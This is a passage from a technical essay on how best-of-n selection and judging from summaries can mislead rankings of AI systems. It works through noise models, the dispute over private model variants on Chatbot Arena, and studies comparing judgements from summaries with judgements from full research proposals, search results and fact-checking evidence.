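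Hu and Tang found that most rewritten instructions differed little but a few were disastrous, much like the set with the failure. Rare disasters make the spread of quality look large, which suggests that the scores are reliable, but they don't show how well the scores separate the top candidates. The normal model therefore overestimated reliability in such cases. Using the actual distribution of quality almost halved the average prediction error.

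This assumes the summaries reveal the failure. If the failed output's summary reads like the other nine, the reviewer picks that output one time in ten, and the chosen output deserves a 5.6 on average, no better than a random choice. The error then depends on quality, because the worst output's summary overstates its quality the most.

Rare but very large errors can make the pick worse as candidates are added. Imagine that summaries are accurate except that 5% of them, regardless of the output's quality, include an invented result so impressive that it always wins. The chance of at least one invented result is 40% among ten candidates and 64% among twenty. A pick with an invented result is worth 0 on average, the same as a random output. With σ_q = 1, the pick is worth 0.92 on average with ten candidates but only 0.67 with twenty. The larger pool tends to contain better proposals, but they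 are also more likely to lose to an invented result.

### Several reviewers of one summary

Averaging several reviewers' scores removes their individual errors but not the errors in a summary they all read, so its benefit depends on how much of the noise comes from each. Split the noise into two parts, e = c + u, where c comes from the summary and u from the individual reviewer. Both vary from one output to the next. If k reviewers read the same summary and make independent individual errors, the variance of the error in their average score is

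σ_c² + σ_u² / k

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. Suppose the summary and the reviewer each contribute half of the noise variance in the worked example.

| Reviewers per summary | Pick's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Adding two reviewers brings more than half of the improvement that any number of extra reviewers could. Even with unlimited reviewers, the pick remains well short of the 1.54 available from the full view. Giving each reviewer a different summary would also average out part of c.

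Reviewers can also share errors because they have the same training or tastes. Arbuzov calculates that averaging the scores of twelve reviewers whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent reviewers, but it cuts individual noise to 29% of one reviewer's. The average score is therefore much more stable but not much more accurate. The calculation uses assumed values, and Arbuzov notes that nobody has yet estimated these biases for a real panel.

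We can't tell from the scores alone how large the shared error is. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. For any set of scores, if one output is really a point better than we thought and the error its reviewers share is a point lower, every score and every disagreement between reviewers stays the same. No analysis of the scores can therefore distinguish the two situations without a reference judgement.

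Noise in the reference judgement can also look exactly like an error that the summary reviewers share. If the expert who reads the full proposal underrates it by a point, all the summary reviewers appear to have overrated it by a point. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference judgements with independent errors can separate the expert's mistakes from the reviewers' shared errors, because a mistake in one reference judgement doesn't tend to appear in the other.

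## How best-of-n selection can put the weaker system first

Selection can distort a ranking because it often raises some systems' scores more than others. The size of the rise depends on how many outputs a system enters, how much they differ in quality and how noisy their summaries are. The calculations below use the normal model from the previous section, with independent errors and no summary shift. Nobody appears to have measured the whole effect on real summaries of AI outputs.

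### When one system enters more outputs

Suppose A and B are the same model under two names. A enters ten proposals in a pool, B enters five, and a reviewer picks the best of the fifteen. Each proposal is equally likely to come first, so A supplies the top pick two-thirds of the time. This result doesn't depend on the normal model, and it is the same whether the reviewer reads every word or picks at random.

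A system with more proposals can also supply the top pick half the time despite lower average quality. If each system's proposals have a standard deviation of one point and the reviewer judges them without error, this happens when A's average is 0.38 points below B's. With summary noise of σ_e = 1 for both systems, the gap can grow to 0.53 points with the same result, because noise hides part of the difference in quality while A still has twice as many proposals.

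A system with more proposals keeps its advantage even if only one proposal from each system is shortlisted. When the judge sees every proposal in full, the best of A's ten averages 1.54 and the best of B's five averages 1.16, so A's finalist would be 0.38 points better on average even though the systems are identical.

That finalist really is better, so whether the result is fair depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. If A costs half as much to run as B, a laboratory with a fixed budget can get ten proposals from A or five from B, and it should compare the best of each. But if an organiser wants to know which system writes better proposals, the result is misleading, because the difference comes entirely from the number of entries. The same distinction applies to the study by Si and colleagues, whose AI entries were the top-ranked of thousands. Their result is evidence about a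 whole procedure for generating and ranking ideas, and much weaker evidence about a typical idea from the model.

### When one system's outputs vary more

Equal numbers don't guarantee the same order at every n. Let A's outputs have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let B's have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. B is worse on average but less consistent, so it produces more very good outputs and more very bad ones. If the reviewer can identify the best output from each system,

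expected best from A = m_n

expected best from B = −0.3 + 1.5 m_n

| Outputs per system | Best from A | Best from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.01 |

A is ahead when the best of two outputs is taken from each system, and B is ahead with the best of three. B overtakes A once m_n exceeds 0.6, the gap between the means (0.3) divided by the gap between the standard deviations (0.5). A wins 57% of comparisons between one random output from each system, but B wins 67% when the best of ten from each is compared.

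Both results are correct. B suits a laboratory that will choose among ten proposals, while A suits someone who will use a single proposal without reading it first, especially if a bad one would have serious consequences. About 13% of B's outputs fall more than two points below A's average, compared with 2% of A's. A best-of-ten ranking misleads readers who assume the winner is also the better choice for a single request.

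If the summaries are equally noisy for both systems (σ_e = 1), B still ranks first in this example, as it does with a full view. The outputs picked from ten summaries would deserve scores of 1.09 for A and 1.62 for B, both lower than the best available.

### When one system's summaries are noisier

Now suppose the systems are equally good, with a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but B's summaries are less reliable. Summary noise is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. This could happen if the organiser shows only opening lines, and B puts its main idea at the start of some proposals and near the end of others. The table gives the average score and true quality of each system's pick.

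| Proposals per system | Score of A's pick | Score of B's pick | Quality of A's pick | Quality of B's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.64 | 1.67 | 1.32 |

When each system makes ten proposals, B's pick looks 0.46 points better than A's but is 0.29 points worse. In a single contest, B's pick scores higher 66% of the time, although A's pick is actually better about 60% of the time.

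B can also win when its proposals are worse on average. If we lower the quality of every B proposal by 0.4 points, B's pick still scores higher than A's, 1.78 to 1.72, though it deserves only 0.69, half as much as A's pick.

A's proposals are better on average, and its selected proposal is also better, so ranking B first is wrong both for a person who wants one proposal and for a laboratory that wants the best of ten. The first row of the table shows that selection causes this error. With only one proposal from each system, the noise is as likely to lower B's score as to raise it, and two equally good systems tie on average.

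An organiser can't detect this problem from the scores alone. B's summary scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, but they would have the same spread if the summaries were perfect and B's quality varied that much. In that case the true quality of B's pick would be 2.18, and the win would be fair. To tell real variation from noise, someone has to check some of the outputs or have several independent summaries written for each.

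### Discounting each summary by its reliability

A reviewer who knows how noisy each system's summaries are can avoid the reversal. The reliability of the scores, λ, is 0.8 for A (1 / 1.25) and 0.5 for B (1 / 2). The best estimate of an output's quality moves its score towards the system's average:

estimated quality = μ + λ(s − μ)

Here both averages are 0, so the reviewer multiplies A's scores by 0.8 and B's by 0.5. A summary from B that scores 2.4 is then worth 1.2, less than a summary from A that scores 1.7 and is worth 1.36. On average, this lowers the score of A's pick from 1.72 to its true value of 1.38, and the score of B's pick from 2.18 to its true value of 1.09. A's pick now scores higher than B's 66% of the time, as often as B's scored higher before the adjustment.

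The discount shrinks all of a system's scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which proposal wins within that system. It can change which of the two picks scores higher, but only if the systems get different discounts. If the reviewer multiplied every score by 0.65, B's pick would still lead, 1.41 to 1.12.

The figures don't have to be exact. In this example, the systems come out in the right order on average as long as B's multiplier is at least about a fifth smaller than A's, and B's correct multiplier is more than a third smaller. But a blind reviewer doesn't know which multiplier to use, so the organiser would have to apply the discount after the scoring. The discount also doesn't remove any summary shift. If a system's summaries all look a point too good, its average is still a point too high.

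### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented real case of best-of-n selection is companies' private testing on Chatbot Arena. As Chiang and colleagues describe, voters there see both models' full answers, so the case is evidence about selection but not about judging from summaries.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. This let them count Meta's 27 private variants, ten from Google and, in the site's separate ranking for vision models, another 16 from Meta. In the abstract of the conference version, they add that the company with 27 variants then made one public, and it ranked second. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

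The paper uses simulations to estimate how much a company gains by choosing among variants. The variants had an average strength of 1200, and the expected score of the best one rose as the company tested more. The paper's list of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but its description of the simulation gives about 50 for twenty. Both figures can't be true of the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain.

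The 50-point figure is probably the later one. LMArena, the organisation then running the site, criticised an original plot that showed gains of over 100 points and used scores drawn directly from a normal distribution. According to the description that gives the 50-point gain, the researchers instead generated individual comparisons and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. The conference abstract gives neither figure. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 50-point lead means winning 57% of the time and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

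In another simulation, a model family with a lower average score overtook a better one because its maker published the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one. This is the same effect of unequal numbers, but with whole models instead of proposals.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, that scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Nine other models ranked between the two 32B versions. In either case, a company that could keep the higher score would gain several places.

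### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than statistical noise (it gave the lower score as 1054). It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and said that this gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test variants if the site had capacity and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

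The point about overlapping intervals is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Singh and colleagues knew that the copies were equally good. They argue that a company allowed to keep the higher score can benefit from the noise. If the published ranges are the usual 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

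The intervals for the two versions of the larger model also overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. A 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

### A better variant or a lucky one

A company that tests many variants and selects the one with the best score can gain in two ways. It may find a variant that voters really prefer, or it may choose one whose early votes happened to be favourable. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the original simulation combined the two. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the gain from luck is an error.

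Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true strengths average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. By the formulas for one system's pick, the top variant will score about 1245 on average, and its true strength will average about 1236. Of the 45-point gain over the average variant, 36 points are real and 9 are luck. A rival whose models average 1230 and who submits only one would rank below the company, even though the rival's typical model is 30 points stronger than the company's. If the 27 variants were equally strong, the gain would be about 20 points and due entirely to luck.

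The two sides' figures differ mostly because the 50-point gain is based on the assumption that the variants vary in strength, while LMArena's 11 points come from simulating identical ones. The 11 points are plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

The number of votes matters more than the number of variants, because m_n grows slowly as variants are added, while the standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. Nobody outside the companies and the site has the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so we can't say how much of Llama 4's position came from luck.

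Finding a better variant is fair if the ranking is meant to show how good the released models are and the company releases the variant it tested. It is misleading if readers take the ranking to show which company usually builds stronger models, or what each could achieve with the same number of attempts. Llama 4's ranking had a further problem because Meta had customised the ranked version. People who downloaded the different version on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, did not benefit from a gain in the ranked version's score. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said it would add the Hugging Face version as a separate entry.

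### How much similar variants help

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) show that the similarity between variants of one model can limit how much a company gains from luck, depending on the test. If all the variants answer the same fixed questions, an easy set raises all their scores together, which doesn't help the company choose among them. Yang and Chen calculate that selecting from 27 variants has the same effect on the evidence needed for a lead as selecting from 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

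Models that give similar answers don't always have closely correlated scores, though. In a family of five models that Yang and Chen trained from the same base, the correlation between two models' results across all the questions was typically 0.89, but that between their overall scores was only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a large general-knowledge test and a small mathematics test, and most of its chance variation came from the small test, where the models agreed less. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in the large test as a random sample too, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

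On Chatbot Arena, each vote concerns a different request, so one variant's luck has little bearing on another's. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public votes on 52 models and found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same company. Each hidden variant therefore gives a company nearly a full extra chance of a lucky score. The first-place model's lead was significant on an ordinary test, but would not be if that model had been the best of 27 variants. One larger gap further down the ranking would still be significant under the same assumption. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its gap to the neighbouring model was too small to be significant even without allowing for selection.

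An 11-point error changes few votes, raising an even chance of winning to about 52%. It can still matter when models are ranked closely together, as with the four that fell within the 17 points between the identical copies. *SOTA or Luck?* finds a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It estimates that selection inflated the two tied leaders' scores of 79.2% by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

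### Arena's policy today

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every private score and set a public limit on private variants, such as three per company at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, but it now warns readers when a score may change. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes after the release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a broader rule from September 2025. Any model tested anonymously and later released has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes.

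That rule remains in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 30, 2026, and in its undated successor, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Companies can still test several variants if the site has capacity, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Arena wants at least 1,000 votes on each model, and typically more, but neither version specifies how many fresh votes are enough. A company that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. This requirement addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4.

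If the early votes stay in the calculation, new votes only gradually reduce the error that luck added to a variant's score. Suppose the score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. The error would fall to about 11 points after 2,000 total votes and to about 7 after 3,000. The "preliminary" label is useful during that period, but readers can't tell from it how many variants the company tested.

The same remedy would work less well for a comparison from summaries. Each new vote on the Arena involves a new request and two new answers, so luck in the earlier answers gradually matters less. But extra reviewers of A and B would usually read the same summaries, so removing the luck in B's pick would require new summaries or a full view.

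## What changes when reviewers see the full work

The formulas for best-of-n selection don't give the size of the errors in summary judgements. Measuring those errors requires having the same items judged from both a shorter and a fuller version. Researchers have done this for research ideas, search results and political claims. In one experiment, the leading side lost its advantage when reviewers saw the fuller version, while in others the fuller version made almost no difference.

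### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts read complete proposals by people and by an AI. All the proposals followed the same template, from the problem to a step-by-step plan, and an AI model then rewrote them in one style. The experts rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of ten), and the difference held in all three statistical tests. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI and 4.68 for people, did not differ significantly.

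In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

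| Average score out of ten | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Overall, the AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 points behind. The first gap is statistically significant, but the second isn't if each idea counts once. If all 181 reviews are counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but that treats several reviews of one project as independent evidence. The study shows convincingly that the AI's lead disappeared, but only suggests that the human ideas were better.

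Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be luck. The AI's top-ranked ideas averaged 4.83 overall in the 2024 study, while the 24 in the follow-up had averaged 5.38 as proposals. Some of the 24 may have had generous reviewers, and their scores would then probably have dropped on any second review. But even if the whole difference was luck, it would explain only about half a point of the two-point fall.

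The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. People reading proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, poorly chosen measures and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

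Some problems were practical. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. A reviewer had praised one of the six AI proposals for its planned analysis with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no human evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas didn't alter the main result, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

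This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judging from a short summary. The first reviewers already had the full proposals, and the second group had results that didn't exist during the first review. The reviewers were also asked different questions, first how effective a method was likely to be and later how effective it had been. The people carrying out the human ideas spent 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for the AI ideas, although reviewers rated the code for both equally good.

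A careful reading of each full proposal can serve as the reference judgement when two AI systems, A and B, compete to write proposals that experts would endorse. But a full reading can still favour the wrong system if a laboratory wants to know which system's ideas lead to better results, and judging from a 100-word summary would add further errors.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger study of short ideas, in which 6,749 scientists judged hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, whereas reviewers' overall scores in the 2024 study rose with novelty. Experts may therefore reward different qualities depending on what they read and how well they know the subject. The scientists also estimated how likely each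 hypothesis was to be true, so testing a sample of the hypotheses in experiments would show how accurate such estimates are.

### Search results

Search engines show a summary of every page they list, so search researchers have a practical reason to study summaries. *The impact of summaries* (2010) describes searching as two steps: people read the summaries, then use them to decide which documents to open. Standard evaluations skip the first step and score the documents directly. *Including summaries in system evaluation* (Turpin, Scholer and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed making summaries part of the evaluation.

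Suppose search engine X finds eight relevant pages and Y finds six, but only four of X's relevant pages have summaries that make them look relevant, compared with five of Y's. X ranks first if experts judge the pages, but someone who opens only the results that look relevant finds more with Y. Summaries are part of the service a search engine provides, so including them makes the evaluation more realistic. A summary of a research proposal, however, is usually only a convenience for the reviewer, and the laboratory that funds the project needs the proposal itself to be good.

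Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Less is Less*, measured how often opening the page changes a judgement. Experienced assessors working for Microsoft rated about 12,000 Bing results on a five-point scale. Each assessor first rated results from only the web address, title and *snippet* (the few lines of text under a search result), then rated the same results again after seeing the page. The second rating served as the reference judgement.

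The assessors needed the page in 48% of cases, either to correct their first rating or to confirm it. They changed the rating in 59% of those cases, or about 28% of all cases. The true error rate may be higher, because people who have just given a rating may be reluctant to change it. Of the changed ratings, 54% had been too high and 46% too low, so most of the error would cancel in an average over many results.

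Errors from judging pages by their snippets would be less likely to cancel out between search engines that return different kinds of pages. Assessors tended to overrate pages with long snippets and underrate pages with short ones. They also often underrated pages with video or other content that a snippet can't show. An engine that returned more videos could therefore score lower than it should when assessors saw only snippets. Kazai and colleagues didn't use the two sets of human ratings to rank search engines, so the size of this effect is unknown.

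Other experiments found that people judge relevance about as well from a short version as from the full document. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 participants judged relevance from full documents or summaries, with 15, 30 or 60 seconds for each. Summaries made judging faster without significantly reducing its quality. Participants found summaries with a 60-second limit the easiest of the six combinations.

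*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports an experiment with the same six combinations, in which 48 participants judged whether newspaper articles were relevant to six topics. Their answers matched the official judgements from NIST, the US standards institute, 72% of the time with a one-paragraph excerpt and 70% with the full article, a difference that isn't statistically significant. They took 10.6 seconds per excerpt and 14.9 seconds per article.

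These excerpts were unusually good because the software that picked them was trained on the official judgements, which also supplied the correct answers. An organiser who wants to use summaries in place of expert judgements wouldn't have those judgements to train on. Participants also had up to a minute to read each full article but spent only 21 seconds on average. The experiment shows that a well-chosen paragraph can match a hurried look at the article, but it provides little evidence about careful reading.

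The averages also hide large differences between topics.

| Topic | Correct with full article | Correct with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in law enforcement | 63% | 80% |
| Sun damage to eyes | 63% | 73% |
| Railway accidents | 82% | 84% |
| Black bear attacks | 70% | 66% |
| Human smuggling | 73% | 66% |
| Radio waves and brain cancer | 70% | 62% |

The smaller gaps could be chance, since each topic had only 20 articles. The larger ones fit the topics' relevance criteria. An article was relevant to the first topic if it discussed any use of dogs in law enforcement, which one paragraph can show. A smuggling incident had to involve at least ten people, and an article on brain cancer had to contain evidence for or against a link with radio waves, details that a single paragraph could easily leave out.

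More time doesn't always improve judgements of relevance. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found that online workers agreed best with expert judgements when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. In *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018) found in a simulation that single sentences could work about as well as full documents for teaching software to find relevant material. That result doesn't show how accurately people judge single sentences.

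### Checking political claims

It should be harder to tell from a summary whether a claim is true than what a page is about. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tested fact-checking from summaries with 120 statements from the site PolitiFact. They recruited 200 online workers in the United States. Half saw web pages as evidence, and the other half saw summaries of the pages by Llama 3 8B, a small AI model. Workers rated the statements on PolitiFact's six-level scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the site's own verdicts.

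Workers chose the correct level 31% of the time whether they saw the pages or the summaries, compared with 17% for random guessing. On average, they missed by 1.27 levels with the pages and 1.30 with the summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.17 levels worse with summaries to 0.11 better, so a large average loss from using summaries is unlikely. Taking the most common of five workers' answers raised accuracy to 42% with pages and 38% with summaries, but that difference isn't significant either.

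The result is less surprising given how the workers used the evidence. In both groups, they opened only one source in about 85% of cases. They spent around 2 minutes 20 seconds on each statement with the full pages and 2 minutes with the summaries, including the time to read the statement and look through the search results. Many of them probably skimmed the pages, as the readers of chatbot answers did in the study by de Langis and colleagues. The small difference in time also means that workers could make only about 15% more judgements with summaries in the same total time.

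Roitero and colleagues also instructed the summariser to focus on points related to the statement. A general summary of the same page might have left out the sentence the workers needed.

Workers agreed with one another significantly more when they used summaries, but they were no more accurate. By contrast, Kazai and colleagues found that assessors agreed more after seeing the pages than after seeing the snippets, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.44.

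### When labels change but rankings don't

None of the experiments on search results and political claims used people's judgements to rank competing systems. Mohtadi and colleagues ranked systems using AI judges. They used GPT-4o's relevance labels to rank 37 search systems on one collection of documents and 59 on another, and checked whether the order matched the one from NIST's official labels, which human assessors had given after seeing the full documents.

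*Kendall's τ* is the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Scores range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. On the larger set of systems, GPT-4o's labels gave a τ of 0.937 with 80-token summaries and 0.938 with full documents, which means it reversed about 3% of the pairs with either version. On the smaller set, it reversed about 4% with summaries and 5% with full documents.

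The rankings were impressively stable, but that evidence comes from the two collections where summarizing removed the least text. Their summaries were hardly shorter than the originals, and using them cut the total text GPT-4o had to read, including its instructions, by only 3% on one collection and 7% on the other. In a third collection, the documents averaged 363 tokens, so the summaries removed much more. There, GPT-4o labelled 26% of documents irrelevant from 80-token summaries and 21% from the full text, while the official figure was 37%. Mohtadi and colleagues couldn't rank systems on that collection because the systems' results weren't public.

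The order was also less stable at the top. *Rank-biased overlap* compares two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the first few places. With one common measure of search quality, the overlap on the larger set of systems fell from 0.79 with full documents to 0.70 with summaries. With another measure, it rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95. This probably doesn't matter for a rough ordering of 59 systems, but it does matter for identifying the best one.

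Labels can change without changing the ranking, partly because of averaging. Each system's score combines labels for many documents, so errors tend to cancel out if they are unrelated to which system found the document. Errors don't cancel this way in a best-of-n comparison, because its result depends on the few outputs that reviewers pick. A summariser that preserves the average ranking of A and B could still lead reviewers to pick the wrong proposal from each.

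### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. Only two of them produced rankings, and the one with AI judges used the shortest texts.

| Study | Judges | Shorter and fuller view | Reference | Effect of the fuller view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | Language-technology researchers | Proposal; finished project | Scores for the finished project | AI ideas lost their lead |
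| Kazai and colleagues | Professional assessors | Search snippet; web page | Same person's second rating | About 28% of labels changed |
| Rahbariasl | Mostly students | One paragraph; news article | Official labels | Similar accuracy overall, large differences by topic |
| Roitero and colleagues | Online workers | AI summary; web page | PolitiFact's verdicts | Similar accuracy, less agreement |
| Mohtadi and colleagues | AI models | AI summary; document | Official labels | Labels changed, GPT-4o's ranking barely did |

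Much of the difference arises because the judges needed only one relevant part to call a document relevant, but had to confirm that every essential part of a research plan worked to call it sound.

Suppose a proposal has ten essential steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are sound is 60%. If the summary describes three steps and an expert confirms they are sound, the chance rises to 70%. That still leaves a 30% chance that the proposal fails on a step the summary left out. An expert who checks all ten steps in the full proposal would know whether it is sound.

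Kazai and colleagues' results show a similar problem even for relevance. When assessors lowered a rating after opening the page, they often couldn't highlight any text that explained the change. In 76% of those cases, the reason was that the page lacked a term from the search query. The snippets had suggested that the page covered the whole query, and assessors could see that part was missing only by opening the page.

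The full text also has to contain the information reviewers need. They can check a proposal's sample size, control conditions and data, but not its results. Finished papers include results, and Si and colleagues report 66% and 72% agreement for two sets of papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, compared with 56% for proposals on the same measure. The reviewers and the work they judged also differed, so missing results may not explain the whole gap.

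Reviewers may give feasibility little weight even when they have the information to judge it. In the 2024 study, reviewers scored feasibility separately, but those scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with overall scores, compared with 0.85 for excitement. Showing them the full proposals would not by itself have made them judge feasibility more strictly.

A summary is most likely to be enough when one part of the output can answer the question and the summariser is told what the question is. Kazai and colleagues found that snippets worked best when people were looking for a particular website, and less well for long or unusual queries and for questions. They also note that in earlier user studies, summaries written around the search query were useful for judging relevance. For A and B, a summariser told that reviewers care about feasibility could keep the required data, equipment and staff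 and drop the background, but it would still miss problems that only an expert would recognise.

The purpose of the comparison also affects how much error is acceptable. A summary may be enough to rule out proposals on the wrong topic, because mistakes about relevance are fairly unlikely and easy to correct later. It is a weaker basis for deciding which of two plausible proposals will work.

### Testing best-of-n choices directly

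None of these experiments compared which of several outputs reviewers picked as best when they saw only summaries with which they picked when they saw the full work, and none used long AI reports, code changes or creative writing. They measure parts of the process, but not how often picking the best output from summaries puts the wrong system first.

The 2024 study comes closest to testing this, because it compared two ways of selecting from a pool of ideas written by the same AI. An AI ranker chose one set of 49 ideas and one of the researchers chose another, with only 17 ideas in both. Averaged by idea, the AI ranker's set scored 4.83 overall and the researcher's set scored 5.32, while the human ideas scored 4.69. The AI's lead over the human writers was therefore 0.14 points when the AI ranker selected and 0.63 when the researcher did. This shows how much the selector can matter, but both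 selectors worked from proposals, and neither comparison tested the effect of showing less.

The follow-up gives a rough idea of how well reviewers could have picked successful projects from the written proposals. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. Under the normal model, this correlation is the share of the possible gain that selecting by proposal score would achieve. At face value, picking the highest-scored proposal would have been little better than picking at random.

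Those correlations are based on only 24 AI ideas, so the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Errors in the scores for the finished projects also tend to push the correlations towards zero. The data don't rule out a modest benefit from selection, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

A direct test would need several outputs from each system on many tasks. The organiser would randomly assign reviewers to read either summaries or full outputs. Both groups would pick the best output from each system, then choose between the two picks. The picks would need new scores from other experts or a measured outcome, because the scores that got them selected are likely to be too high. The same experts would also score a random output from each system. If system B led only among the picks, selection would be the likely cause. If B's summaries also made its random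 outputs look too good, summary shift would be part of the problem.

Such a test would have to be large. In the earlier example, where B's summaries were noisier, picking the best of ten summaries gave a proposal from A that was really 0.29 points better than the one from B. Detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 110 topics if the reference scores were perfect, and about 300 if each score had a random error of one point.

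Assigning one full-view reviewer to each of 110 topics, with ten proposals per system on each topic, would mean 2,200 reviews. At 32 minutes per review, the time experts took in the 2024 study, the reviews would take nearly 1,200 hours, not counting the time to write summaries or provide reference judgements. Carrying out the chosen projects would take far more time, since each project in the follow-up took about 100 hours.

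Programming would be an easier place to start. One group of reviewers could choose among code changes after reading the agents' descriptions, and another after reading the code itself. Researchers could then run hidden tests on every change to see which ones worked and measure how much quality each group lost by missing the best one. The result might not carry over to research proposals, whose flaws are harder to test for, but it would show whether choosing from summaries can reverse a ranking in practice.

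## How to design the review and correct its results

An organiser can limit the errors that summaries and selection cause, and estimate some of those that remain. No experiment has tested the whole procedure below on AI outputs, so the case for it depends on evidence about its parts.

| Step | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target quantity | A ranking that answers the wrong question | Every error of measurement |
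| 2. Take the same number of outputs, n, from each system | An advantage from extra attempts | An advantage from noisier summaries |
| 3. Use one summariser for all outputs | Self-promotion and differences in length | Details lost from one system more than the other |
| 4. Hide system names and randomise the order | Favouritism and position effects | Recognisable writing styles |
| 5. Shortlist outputs from their summaries | Time spent on weak outputs | Strong outputs rejected by mistake |
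| 6. Have new reviewers read the finalists in full | Inflated scores for the picks | Flaws that even a full view can't reveal |
| 7. Have them read a random sample of rejected outputs too | Unnoticed summary shift | Chance error in a small sample |

### Setting up the comparison

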